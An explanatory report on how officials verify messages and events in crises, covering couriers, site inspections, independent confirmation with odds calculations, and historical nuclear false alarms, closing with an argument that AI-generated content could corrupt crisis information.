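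The arrangement that made him hard to find also slowed his replies. The Washington Examiner's *Iran negotiations slowed by supreme leader's isolation* (2026) relays that US officials told CBS News in May that every piece of information he received was out of date and that Washington could wait a long time for a response. They gave no figures. In July, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that a six-member committee had made decisions "on the spot" during the talks because the top leadership was hard to reach, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran FM reveals security committee led nuclear talks*. A government that relies on couriers therefore has to settle beforehand which decisions subordinates may make while they wait.

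A chain of couriers also gives an attacker more people to corrupt. If each of five couriers independently has a 2% chance of working for the enemy, the chance that at least one does is almost 10%.

Few institutions need to go this far. After the SolarWinds hack, US federal courts announced in January 2021 that they would accept their most sensitive filings on paper or on a secure device such as a thumb drive. They would store these filings on computers with no network connection, while the rest of their business stayed online.

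### Interception, bribery and deceived couriers

A courier protects against an attacker who can only forge content, provided that the recipient checks the courier's identity and doesn't simply trust a uniform. A courier also protects against an attacker who has taken over a minister's account or phone number, because the message uses neither. An attacker who controls only the network can't reach the letter but may learn the courier's departure time and route from intercepted calls, so the ministry should not discuss the trip by telephone.

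An attacker with people on the roads can stop a courier's car or follow it to the recipient. US intelligence found Osama bin Laden in 2011 by tracing his courier. Face-to-face meetings carry the same risk of being followed. Senior Iranian officials reportedly avoided visiting Khamenei for fear that Israel would track them to his hiding place.

Bribery is harder to detect, because a corrupt courier is the person the recipient expects and carries the right papers. Sending two couriers from different departments, who travel together and each sign the receipt, makes bribery more expensive. Even so, the recipient can't tell from the envelope's contents whether a courier showed the order to somebody on the way.

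An honest courier can deliver a false order if someone has deceived the office that sends him. Suppose an impostor rings the ministry's duty desk at night, using a clone of the minister's voice, and dictates an order. The clerk types it, seals it and gives it to a courier whom the governor has known for years. The courier's face, the token and the seal are all genuine, so the governor has more reason to believe the false order than if it had come by telephone. The governor should ask the courier, "Who gave you this, and did you see the minister approve it?" It is safer still for the minister to hand the courier the order herself. If she can't, the duty desk has to verify her call before it sends anyone.

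There may also be too few trusted couriers. A ministry with 20 suitable people and 50 provinces can't reach every province in one round, and each courier who goes by road is away for almost seven hours. The ministry can send couriers to the most important offices first, or have each courier visit several offices on one route.

### What people can learn by meeting

When two officials meet, each can recognise the other's face, build, manner and way of arguing all at once. This works best between people who know each other well, because people are much better at recognising someone familiar than at matching a stranger to a photograph. A ministry that wants to know whether a general really gave an order should therefore send one of his former colleagues rather than a guard with a photograph.

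The visitor can ask questions that no script covers, such as what the two of them quarrelled about on a trip last spring, and can follow up on a vague answer. An impostor on a video call could search for facts off camera or have software suggest replies, which would be much harder to hide in person.

The visitor can also look for signs that the general is being coerced, such as armed strangers in the corridor or missing aides. He can suggest a walk outside and see whether anyone forbids it. A duress code is still worth using in person even if he finds no such signs, because the people making the threat may be holding the general's family somewhere else.

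Meeting someone in person does little to show whether they are telling the truth, because people are only slightly better than chance at spotting lies. An honest person may also be misinformed, so the visitor still needs an independent source to check what they say.

A meeting also convinces mainly the people who attend it. Israel National News' *Iran's Foreign Minister admits he has yet to meet Mojtaba Khamenei* (2026) reports that Araghchi had not met his leader by 5 December, although he insisted that Khamenei was in full control. The president had reportedly met Khamenei several times. The judiciary announced in October that its chief had also met him, but gave no date or place and released no footage. People who were not at these meetings have only the word of officials who want the leadership to look intact. Rumours that others write Khamenei's statements are no better supported, since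 one came from an unnamed defence source in Israel, which is at war with Iran.

In September, Iranian media published a picture of a letter to the commander of the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force and presented it as Khamenei's handwriting, according to *رونمایی تازه رسانه‌های حکومتی؛ دستخط مجتبی خامنه‌ای خطاب به فرمانده هوافضای سپاه* (2026), a report on the Persian-language site Gooya News. The commander could examine the paper and ask who had brought it, but the public saw only an image, which anyone with a sample of the handwriting could have forged.

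Foreign governments have the same difficulty. Axios' *Inside Trump's secret backchannel to Iran's Revolutionary Guard* (2026) describes Washington's need to be sure it is talking to the people who make the decisions, and to find mediators both sides trust. A mediator who met Khamenei in person could ask him a new question and watch him write the answer, which would be much better evidence than another published letter.

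### Robert Kennedy and the Soviet ambassador

During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to speak on his behalf with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. The two men already knew each other, so each could be sure who he was talking to, but their meetings show how much else can remain uncertain.

Officials who meet in person can correctly identify each other and still come away with false information. On the evening of 23 October 1962, Robert Kennedy went to the Soviet embassy and reminded the ambassador, Dobrynin, that some six weeks earlier he had told Kennedy there were no long-range missiles in Cuba. Dobrynin confirmed having said it. The statement was false, but Dobrynin wrote in his memoirs that Moscow had not told him about the missiles. Kennedy in turn misled Dobrynin by saying he had come on his own and not on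 the president's instructions. In his *Memorandum From Attorney General Kennedy to President Kennedy* (1962), written the next day, Kennedy told his brother that he had made the points "as you suggested".

The decisive meeting took place four days later, after Soviet forces had shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba. Robert Kennedy wrote in *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962) that he telephoned the ambassador at about 7:15 p.m. and asked him to come to the Justice Department at 7:45. The two men could meet about half an hour after the call because they were in the same city. Dobrynin then had to report to Moscow by coded telegram, which was slow at the time.

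The president also sent Khrushchev a formal letter that evening, offering not to invade Cuba if the Soviet missiles left. According to the National Security Archive, he had his brother convey a second promise, to remove American missiles from Turkey, because he wanted to keep it secret from the public and NATO allies. Moscow could check what Robert Kennedy said about Cuba against the letter, but for the promise about Turkey it had only his word, as reported by Dobrynin.

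Dobrynin told Moscow that he and Robert Kennedy had "talked alone" in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962). With no third person there to take notes, the two sides soon disagreed over how to record the conversation in writing. On 29 October, Dobrynin brought Kennedy an unsigned letter from Khrushchev to the president. The missing signature mattered little because a known ambassador had delivered the letter by hand. Kennedy read it twice and thought it misstated what he had said on 27 October, according to the Office of the Attorney General's *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962). He said nothing and let Dobrynin leave. After consulting Secretary of State Dean Rusk and the Soviet specialist Llewellyn Thompson, he saw the ambassador again at 2:15 the next afternoon.

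Most officials don't need that much secrecy. They can each bring a note-taker, write down what they have agreed and sign two copies before they part, which takes perhaps ten minutes.

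## Going to the site

An official can send someone to see whether an explosion has really destroyed a bridge. Callbacks, codes and couriers help to establish who sent a report, but a visit checks whether the report is true, so it can work even when nobody knows where the report came from. Getting an answer may take minutes if someone trustworthy is already nearby, or months if a laboratory has to analyse what the visitors bring back.

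### Planning a visit

Suppose a governor receives a video of water pouring through a broken dam above a town.

1. Write down what people would see if the report were true. The river below the dam would be rising and the reservoir falling. It also helps to split the claim into parts. "The enemy blew up the dam" means that the dam has broken, that an explosion broke it and that the enemy set off the explosion. An observer may confirm the break at a glance and never learn who caused it.

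2. Find the nearest trusted person. This could be the dam keeper, a fire station downstream or a police post with a view of the river. The governor's staff should take the number from their own directory and give the location as coordinates as well as a name.

3. Send more than one observer, preferably from different organisations, and have them report before they compare notes. As with a second channel, a second observer adds little if the two share a car and an escort.

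4. Have them report over a separately authenticated channel, such as a radio with one-time codes that they took with them. They also need a duress code.

5. Record what they could not see. "We saw the western half from the road at 14:20, and fog hid the rest" is more useful than "dam intact". When inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, visited a research reactor in Kharkiv that had no electricity, the IAEA reported that they had checked the building's design but could not reach the nuclear material.

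### The Pentagon picture, minute by minute

On 22 May 2023, a picture of black smoke beside what was supposed to be the Pentagon spread on Twitter. It was probably AI-made. The main events, in Washington time, were:

- 10:06 a.m.: A Twitter account posts the claim, according to TweakTown's *AI photo of Pentagon explosion causes panic and stock market dip*. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is up 0.02%.
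- 10:09: The index is down 0.15%, according to Punching Up's *A fake burning Pentagon shows AI's potential* (2023).
- 10:10: An official in Arlington, the county where the Pentagon stands, hears about the reports.
- Just before 10:30: The county fire department posts a denial, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

The index fell by at most about 0.3%, while gold and government bonds briefly rose. PolitiFact found that one Twitter user who had spread the claim backed away from it 11 minutes later.

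The Arlington official described his check in The Western Journal's *Frightening AI-Generated Image Goes Viral*. No fire or medical calls had come in, and no building in Arlington looked like the one pictured. He asked the Defense Department and the Pentagon's own police, then posted the denial. The check took only 20 minutes because he didn't have to send anyone. The police were already at the site, and he knew the area.

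If nobody has called to report an explosion beside one of the world's largest office buildings, that is strong evidence that there wasn't one, because thousands of people would have heard it. A lack of calls would be weak evidence in a remote forest, where few people would hear an explosion.

The denial also needed checking, because a forger could have posted it. A fire department spokesman confirmed to the Associated Press (AP) that the denial was authentic, according to Dogwood's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly sends jitters through stock market*. The Pentagon police did not answer the AP's emails and calls.

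The market fell within four minutes, so a 20-minute check came too late for traders. An official deciding whether to evacuate nearby offices could have got a partial answer sooner by calling the county's emergency dispatchers, who already knew that nobody had reported a fire.

### Who fired the missile at Przewodów

On 15 November 2022, during a large Russian attack on Ukraine, a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. That night, a hoaxer posing as Emmanuel Macron reached President Duda. Villagers knew at once that something had exploded, but the first claims about who had fired the missile were wrong.

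The missile landed at 3:40 p.m. Shortly before 8 p.m. Polish time, AP cited a single anonymous US intelligence official in reporting that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. AP later withdrew the claim in its *Correction*. Soon after midnight, Poland's foreign ministry announced that a "Russian-made missile" had landed and summoned the Russian ambassador. The statement was true but easy to misread, because Ukraine also fires Soviet- and Russian-made missiles. Ukrainska Pravda (2022) reported that Poland had confirmed the missile was Russian.

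By about 7 a.m., some 15 hours after the impact, AP was reporting a preliminary US assessment that the missile was Ukrainian. Later that day Duda said there was "a high probability that it was a Ukrainian air defense missile", according to Meduza's *'Likely an accident from Ukrainian air defenses'* (2022).

Investigators at the crater could work back from the wreckage to the launch area:

1. The fragments came from an S-300, an air-defence missile that both armies used.
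2. Such a missile can fly no more than 90 km. It could not have come from Russia, and Belarus is 150 km from the village, as Ukrainska Pravda's *Polish investigators say Ukrainian air defence missile fell in Przewodów* (2023) explains.
3. A Polish-American team examined the depth of the crater and calculated the direction of flight and the fuel used, a presidential adviser said in The Kyiv Independent's *There is evidence that Ukrainian air defense missile fell in Przewodow* (2022).

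The team also had video of the event, and a NATO aircraft had reportedly tracked the missile. It is unclear how much Duda's statement the next day was based on the crater rather than the tracking data. But outside experts can check the fragments and the range limit without having to trust anyone's radar data.

Ukraine, which had blamed Russia, asked for access. Its experts arrived on 18 November, three days after the impact, and stayed about three hours, according to Notes from Poland's *Ukrainian investigators arrive at site of missile strike in Poland* (2022). Poland refused to share control of the investigation. In September 2023, it officially concluded that a Ukrainian missile had missed its target and failed to self-destruct. Kyiv denied this, and Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine does not consider investigation into Przewodów missile crash complete* (2023) quotes a Ukrainian official as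 saying that Ukraine's own commission had yet to present its findings. Polish prosecutors eventually suspended the case while they waited for Ukrainian replies. The physical evidence supports the Polish account, but a government that sees a site late and briefly can more easily reject what others found there.

Waiting to speak also has a drawback. The Polish government's initial silence encouraged conspiracy theories, according to Gasyna, a scholar of Polish culture at the University of Illinois. The government could have said early on, "A missile has killed two people. We do not yet know who fired it."

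Poland moved faster after a missile hit a field at Tarnawa-Kolonia on 30 July 2026. Radar detected the intrusion at about 3:40 a.m., residents heard an explosion at about 4:00, and police soon found a crater ten metres wide, according to Shelton's *Poland says Russian ballistic missile violated airspace* (2026). Soldiers searched about three square kilometres, and prosecutors finished examining the site that evening, according to European Pravda's *Poland to continue investigating Russian missile crash with help from Ukrainian expert* (2026).

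A Ukrainian expert arrived that evening too. The next day, prosecutors identified a Kh-101 cruise missile made near Moscow between April and June, according to Euromaidan Press' *The Russian missile that hit Poland was made only months earlier* (2026). This case was easier because only Russia fires the Kh-101. Even so, investigators could not tell from the visit whether the missile had strayed or been aimed at Poland.

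### Inspecting for a "dirty bomb"

On 23 October 2022, Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, alleged that Ukraine was preparing a dirty bomb, which uses an ordinary explosive to scatter radioactive material. The next day, Ukraine asked the IAEA in writing to inspect the two sites Russia had named. The agency already knew both sites and had found nothing undeclared at one of them a month earlier, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Inspectors to Visit Two Nuclear Locations in Ukraine* (2022).

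On 31 October, the agency announced that inspections had begun, AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog starts 'dirty bomb' claims inspections in Ukraine* (2022) reported. On 3 November it announced that inspectors had finished at three sites, all of which Russia had mentioned:

- the Institute for Nuclear Research in Kyiv;
- the Eastern Mining and Processing Plant in Zhovti Vody;
- the Pivdennyi Machine-Building Plant in Dnipro.

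The inspectors concentrated on shielded containers and "hot cells" (shielded rooms for handling radioactive material), where someone could keep a strong radioactive source. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2022) records that they had unrestricted access, completed every planned check and found no indications of undeclared nuclear activities or materials.

Eight days passed between the allegation and the announcement that inspections had begun, long enough to remove a container. The inspectors therefore also took environmental samples, which can reveal traces of earlier work (IAEA, 2022). By March 2023 the final analysis had found nothing either, according to *Nuclear safety, security and safeguards in Ukraine* (Kitsell, 2023), a British statement to the IAEA's board.

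Interfax's *IAEA inspection finds no sign of unregistered nuclear activity* reported that Vladimir Putin had himself called on 27 October for an IAEA inspection. His request made the result harder for Moscow to dismiss, but Kitsell noted that the Russian ambassador was still trying to revive the allegations in March.

### Why the answers took minutes, days or months

| Case | Who was nearby | First well-founded answer | Fuller answer |
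|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon picture, 2023 | Local officials and Pentagon police | About 20 minutes | Not needed |
| Przewodów, 2022 | Polish authorities | Within about a day | Ten months |
| Tarnawa-Kolonia, 2026 | Polish police and soldiers | The same day | The next day |
| "Dirty bomb" sites, 2022 | No IAEA team at the named sites | 11 days | About four months |

Distance explains some of the differences, but who controls the site matters just as much. Poland could send police to its own fields without permission. The IAEA needed an invitation, and Ukraine sent one within a day because it wanted the inspection. A government that feared the result could have spent weeks negotiating over dates and which buildings inspectors could enter. An outright refusal is a reason for suspicion but not proof, since a military site may contain secrets unrelated to the allegation.

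Danger can make even a short trip take longer. In December 2024, a drone hit and badly damaged an IAEA vehicle on the road to Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, though nobody was hurt, according to Reuters' *Drone hits IAEA vehicle on road to Russian-held Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant* (2024). Before sending observers, an office should ask whether the answer is worth the risk to them, and whether someone already at the site could provide it.

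Laboratory work takes longest, so officials should agree beforehand which decisions can wait for the results. Observers can report within a minute that a building is standing, but they cannot rule out earlier work with radioactive material just by looking at a clean floor.

### Observers who are already there

The IAEA has kept a team at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant since September 2022. Russian forces hold the plant, which is close to the front line. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, was already trying to arrange a mission on 11 August 2022, so it took at least three weeks to get the first team there. After that, the team could sometimes check a reported explosion by walking across the site.

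In late 2022 the team had four experts, who rotated every three to four weeks. They had their own communications and radiation-monitoring equipment and reported daily to the agency's emergency centre in Vienna.

In August 2024, the team heard that a drone's explosive had detonated just outside the plant's protected area. The experts went there immediately and found damage that seemed to come from such a drone, according to UN News' *Ukraine* (2024). The damage was about 100 metres from the plant's only remaining main power line. No minute-by-minute record of the visit is public. However, an expert can walk a kilometre in about 12 minutes, while a new mission would first have needed permission, transport and a safe route.

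Even a standing team can be delayed. After a reported strike on a turbine building one Saturday, the experts did not see the damage until Sunday morning, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA says turbine building damage 'consistent with impact of a drone'*. They found a damaged hatch several levels up and burned optical fibre, which some drones trail behind them to receive commands. They had to shelter from more drones during the visit. Their instruments showed normal radiation, and they asked to see inside the building.

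The agency did not say who had sent the drone. Grossi has said it would need "indisputable evidence" to do so. This caution probably helps the team stay, since both sides might otherwise treat it as an opponent. A government that wants to know who attacked therefore needs other evidence.

Russia can also limit what the experts see. The IAEA reported that they once got access to a damaged workshop four kilometres from the plant. On another occasion, the Russian-installed administration kept them out of a training centre that a drone had hit, according to Ukrinform's *IAEA reports drone attack on training center at Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant*.

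Standing teams are expensive. Keeping four experts at one plant takes 1,460 person-days a year. The IAEA's nine shorter missions to Ukraine in 2022 took 360 in total, according to its *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2023). A government can observe important sites in its own country more cheaply by registering people who already work there, such as dam keepers and station managers, and giving them codes to authenticate their reports.

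### Staged scenes and misleading visits

An attacker who controls a place can prepare it to mislead visitors. In June 1944, the Nazi authorities showed a Red Cross delegate and two Danish officials around the Theresienstadt ghetto. Before the visit, the authorities had painted buildings, planted gardens and deported thousands of prisoners to Auschwitz to make the ghetto look less crowded. The visitors followed a prepared route, and the delegate wrote a favourable report. His report was more convincing, and more harmful, because he had been there in person.

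Observers can make staging harder by arriving unannounced, choosing their own route and asking to see rooms that are not on the tour. They should speak to people with no escort present, though frightened people may still lie. They can also look for things that are hard to fake at short notice, such as the water level along ten kilometres of river.

If observers have to accept a guided tour, their report should separate what they saw from what their hosts told them. In 2025, members of the Zaporizhzhia team were taken to two damaged places in the nearby city of Enerhodar. The IAEA's *Update 305* (2025) says they saw debris and broken windows but could not immediately confirm when or how the damage had occurred. A headline such as "UN team confirms shelling" would have overstated their findings.

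Physical evidence can support rival accounts if different people collect it. After a deadly missile strike in the Ukrainian city of Kostiantynivka in 2023, Ukrainian authorities reportedly tried to keep New York Times journalists away from the debris. The reporters eventually reached the scene, collected fragments and concluded that a Ukrainian Buk air-defence missile had probably gone astray, while Ukraine's security service cited other debris as proof of a Russian S-300, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kostiantynivka attack likely caused by defective Ukrainian Buk missile* (2023). Observers should photograph each fragment before moving it, note its position and seal it in front of a witness, so that others can later check where it was found.

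A team can also inspect the wrong place. In April 2023, the wreck of a Russian Kh-55 missile was found near Zamość, a village about 15 km from Bydgoszcz in northern Poland. The better-known Zamość is a city near the Ukrainian border, more than 400 km away. A team given only the name could have driven to the city, found nothing and mistakenly reported that no missile had fallen.

The same missile shows that a poor search proves little. Poland's air operations centre reported the incident on 16 December 2022, but the defence minister sent only a police patrol to search, according to Polish press reports cited by the German think tank DGAP. Nobody found the wreck for four months. In July 2025, prosecutors still could not establish when the missile fell or what path it took, even after experts had examined lichens on the debris, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Poland still investigating fall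 of Russian missile near Bydgoszcz in December 2022* (2025).

A search that finds nothing lowers the probability that an object is there, and lowers it more if the search was likely to find the object. Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that a missile lies in a forest. If a road patrol would spot the missile 20% of the time and sees nothing, the probability falls to (0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5), or 44%. If soldiers would find it 95% of the time and see nothing, the probability falls to about 5%. A report that a search found nothing should therefore give the area searched, the method and the time spent.

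Proving that something exists nowhere in a country is even harder, because an accuser can always name another site. The dirty-bomb inspectors could report only on the three sites they checked.

Forgers can also exploit a genuine visit by publishing altered photographs under the observers' names, which seem credible because people know the visit took place. A photograph of the observers holding a sheet with a fresh word on it no longer proves much, since image software can add the sheet. It is safer for their device to compute a code from each photograph, as it would from the text of an order. The observers should also keep the original files and bring them back in person.

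### Strength of attacker and sites per day

An attacker who can only forge content cannot make an intact dam look broken to observers standing in front of it. The same is true of an attacker who has stolen a minister's account, unless he can use it to send the observers elsewhere. An attacker who controls the network can block or alter their reports, so the observers need codes and an agreed time to return if nobody acknowledges a report.

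An attacker with human helpers is more dangerous, because a corrupt dam keeper can lie on the telephone and a corrupt escort can choose the route. A second observer from another organisation helps, unless the attacker also controls the roads and the site and can therefore stage the scene for both observers or keep them out.

For simple questions, such as whether a bridge is standing, a team might need 30 minutes to drive to each site, 20 to look and 10 to report. At that rate, one team could check eight sites in an eight-hour day, and checking 50 bridges in a day would take seven teams. Four people making five-minute calls could instead ask 50 trusted local contacts in just over an hour, and send teams only where the answers were missing or contradictory.

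Detailed inspections are much slower. Prosecutors took most of a day to inspect the crater at Tarnawa-Kolonia. IAEA inspectors checked two Ukrainian nuclear plants without warning on the same day, 18 April 2023, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *IAEA holds unannounced inspection of Rivne, Khmelnytsky NPPs* (2023). But they may have worked in separate teams, and they already had a legal right to enter.

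## Confirmation from independent institutions

When observers would take too long or cannot reach the site, officials can ask an institution that may already have the answer in its own records or instruments. A court clerk, for example, can look up whether a judge issued the order that a message quotes.

### Whom to ask

An institution is a good source only for what its own people or instruments have observed.

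| Institution | What it can know at first hand | What it usually can't know |
|---|---|---|
| Another ministry | Its own orders, payments and staff movements | Whether other offices carried out the orders |
| Regional authority | Emergency calls, closed roads, what its police and fire crews see | Who planned an attack |
| Allied government | What its own radars, satellites and embassy staff pick up | What happened where it has neither staff nor sensors |
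| Court | Whether it issued a ruling, and the exact text | Whether anyone has obeyed the ruling |
| Election office | The tally sheets it received and the results it announced | Whether people voted freely |
| Scientific network | The time, place and size of a blast, earthquake or radiation leak | Who was responsible |
| News agency with staff present | What its reporters saw and filmed | Whether the officials they quote are right |

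Officials can easily overlook scientific networks as a source of confirmation. Seismic waves travel several kilometres per second, so a station 300 km away can detect a large explosion in about a minute. When Ukraine's Kakhovka dam broke in June 2023, the Norwegian institute NORSAR found signs of an explosion in recordings from a station in Romania, about 620 km away. The recordings gave a time and location but did not show who was responsible.

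### Asking how each source knows

Suppose a ministry receives a video of an explosion at a fuel depot in a distant province.

1. Ask about something the institution records itself. "How many burn patients have you admitted since 14:00?" is better than "Is it true that the depot exploded?", because the second question gives the other person a story to repeat.

2. Use contact details already on file, as for any callback.

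3. Ask, "How do you know?" The answer may be that a crew is at the scene, that the police called, or that everyone is talking about it.

4. Follow each answer back to a person or instrument that observed the event. If the mayor heard it from the police chief, call the police chief and ask who told him.

5. Count origins, not voices. Five people might confirm the explosion: the mayor, the police chief, a television editor and two ambassadors. If the mayor is repeating what the chief's patrol saw, and the other three have only watched the video, there are two origins, the patrol and the video. The video is what the ministry is trying to check, so only the patrol counts.

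6. Look for anything the remaining origins share, such as a supplier, a network or a boss.

### The arithmetic of a second source

Suppose the official starts out thinking that the report is 10% likely to be true, which means odds of 1 to 9. The provincial fire service would confirm a true report 80% of the time and a false one 4% of the time, perhaps by confusing it with another fire. Its confirmation is therefore 80/4 = 20 times likelier if the report is true. The rule for updating is:

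new odds = old odds × (chance of this answer if the report is true ÷ chance of this answer if it is false)

If the fire service confirms the explosion, the odds become 20 to 9, and the probability rises to 20/(20 + 9), or about 69%. If a seismic network with the same error rates then confirms it, the odds become 400 to 9 and the probability about 98%. The second calculation is valid only if the two sources make their mistakes independently.

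Now suppose the second confirmation comes from the mayor, who is repeating what the fire service told him. He would confirm the explosion whether the fire service was right or wrong, so his answer multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 69%. Ten more people repeating the same story would also leave it at 69%.

Often the official can't tell whether the mayor is repeating someone else. If there is a 50% chance that he is, and he is otherwise as reliable as the fire service, he would confirm a true report 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90% of the time and a false one 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 52% of the time. His confirmation would then raise the probability that the report is true only to 79%. If the chance that he is repeating someone is 10%, the probability rises to 93%. Asking him how he knows takes half a minute and can provide most of the gain from 79% to 93%.

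The starting odds also matter. For a much rarer event, with odds of 1 to 999, two independent confirmations of this strength raise the probability to only 29%. A surprise nuclear attack is at least that rare, and several false alarms show how independent checks work when the officers watching for one have very little time.

### A simulated attack on live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at the air defence command NORAD showed a massive Soviet missile attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Press reports blamed a training tape that someone had loaded by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion and says that engineers had been testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow got into the live display.

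The US defence secretary, Harold Brown, gave President Jimmy Carter the sequence in a memorandum attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979):

- At the start, the false attack also appeared automatically at other command centres.
- Within 60 seconds, officers at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the bomber and missile forces noticed signs that did not fit a real attack. NORAD's own staff began to notice them after about a minute.
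- In less than six minutes, an emergency conference concluded that the attack was not real.

The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes for NORAD's own assessment.

The independent check was the raw data from satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's engine, and from radars, which track the missile. Both were working normally and neither showed an attack. The command centres could see some of this data without going through NORAD's computers. Comparing the data and holding the conference caused the delay. Meanwhile, ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not on board.

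Accounts differ on how far the alarm spread. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of the nuclear forces, but *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs. Brown had better access to the records, though he had a reason to reassure the president.

Washington was slower to reassure Moscow. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter on 14 November, after newspapers had reported the story. NORAD later built a separate site for testing software, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

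### Two screens with one faulty source, 1980

Seven months later, a false alarm seemed confirmed because it appeared in two places. At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, a screen at the bomber and missile headquarters showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The duty controller told bomber crews to start their engines. Soon a screen at the Pentagon showed missiles too.

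*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explains that both screens were displaying messages from NORAD. A faulty 46-cent chip in NORAD's communications equipment was replacing some of the zeros in those messages with twos. NORAD's staff had no display of what their equipment was sending out, so when the headquarters called, they could only answer that they saw no missiles.

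Officers at all the command posts rejected the warning within minutes because the direct feeds from the sensors showed nothing, the sequence of launches made no sense, and the numbers at the two headquarters did not match. Until then, the headquarters had told its duty officer to alert the bombers at any sign of an attack. Afterwards, in most cases, the officer first had to compare NORAD's messages with the direct feeds.

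The warning may nearly have reached President Carter. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, recalled a night-time call telling him that 2,200 missiles were on their way. He was a minute away from calling Carter when his assistant rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dated the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, used newly declassified documents to date it to 3 June 1980. The June date also fits the hour of the alarm better.

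### Stanislav Petrov's judgement, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow. A siren went off, and his screen showed a missile launch from the United States. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. About a minute later it reported a second missile, then three more.

Petrov had several reasons to doubt the warning. A group of operators who were also watching the American missile fields told him they saw no missiles, according to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). The warning had also passed almost 30 levels of checks, which struck him as suspiciously good. And he believed nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, as *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) recounts. Less than five minutes after the alarm began, he had decided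 it was false, and he reported a malfunction. He has put the odds that night at 50-50, and he became certain only 23 minutes later, when no missile had landed.

All five warnings came from one satellite, so the four later ones added little. Forden and colleagues think high clouds over a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight straight into the satellite's sensors. The operators who saw no missiles gave Petrov a partly independent check, since they did not rely on the computer, but he was instructed to base his decision on the computer. Soviet ground radars would have provided a fully independent check, but they could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon, which probably meant waiting about 15 minutes.

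The Soviet Union apparently added a satellite with a different viewing angle the following year, so that sunlight could not blind both at once.

*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. If commanders had followed it, they would have had one more independent check after Petrov's, though a terrible one to rely on because it could confirm an attack only after weapons had exploded. The popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is therefore plausible but probably too strong.

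### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii, 2018

On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency warned the whole state of an incoming ballistic missile. James Wiley, a lawyer at the US communications regulator, gave the times in Wiley (2018), *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*:

- 8:05 a.m.: A supervisor starts a drill by playing a recorded call, supposedly from US Pacific Command, the military headquarters for the region. The recording begins and ends with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but also includes "this is not a drill".
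- 8:07: A warning officer sends a real alert to phones, televisions and radios.
- 8:09: The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false.
- 8:10: The director tells Pacific Command that there has been no launch, which it already knows.
- 8:12: The agency stops the alert from going out again. This does not erase the message from anyone's phone.
- 8:20: The agency posts a denial on social media.
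- 8:24: The governor shares the denial. He said later that he had not known his Twitter password.
- 8:45: The agency sends a correction to phones, televisions and radios.

The officer told the agency he or she had heard "this is not a drill" but not the word "exercise". Colleagues in the same room had heard "exercise" and knew that no missile was coming. Asking any of them or calling Pacific Command back would have prevented the alert, but the agency's rules required neither, and the software only prompted the officer to confirm.

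The agency knew by 8:09 that the warning was false, but it took another 36 minutes to tell the public. Nobody had prepared a correction message or decided which type of alert to use for it. Staff met about this at 8:27 and then called the federal emergency agency. They needed two attempts to get through, but everyone on the call agreed within 45 seconds. Residents who tried to check by telephone found the lines congested. Many could see the warning on several devices, but these were not independent confirmation because one click had sent every copy.

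The agency now requires two officers to approve every alert and has written a correction in advance. Any office that issues warnings needs both safeguards, because dual approval prevents some false alarms and a prepared correction limits the damage from the rest.

### Could AI contaminate the sources themselves?

Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, argued in 2026 that AI-made content could increase the risk of nuclear escalation by corrupting the information that decision-makers rely on. His essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, starts with how easy such content is to make. Language models can produce huge volumes of convincing text, and increasingly images and video, and people need little expertise to use them, so many more groups can attempt a deception.

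In an excerpt in the Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment…* (2026), Lin writes that fabricated material shapes early assessments and crisis briefings, including deepfakes, false eyewitness accounts, synthetic intelligence feeds and altered satellite data. Analysts have to treat each plausible lead as potentially real, which uses up their time and leaves leaders less time to decide. For example, 100 false leads that take ten minutes each to dismiss would occupy two analysts for an eight-hour shift.

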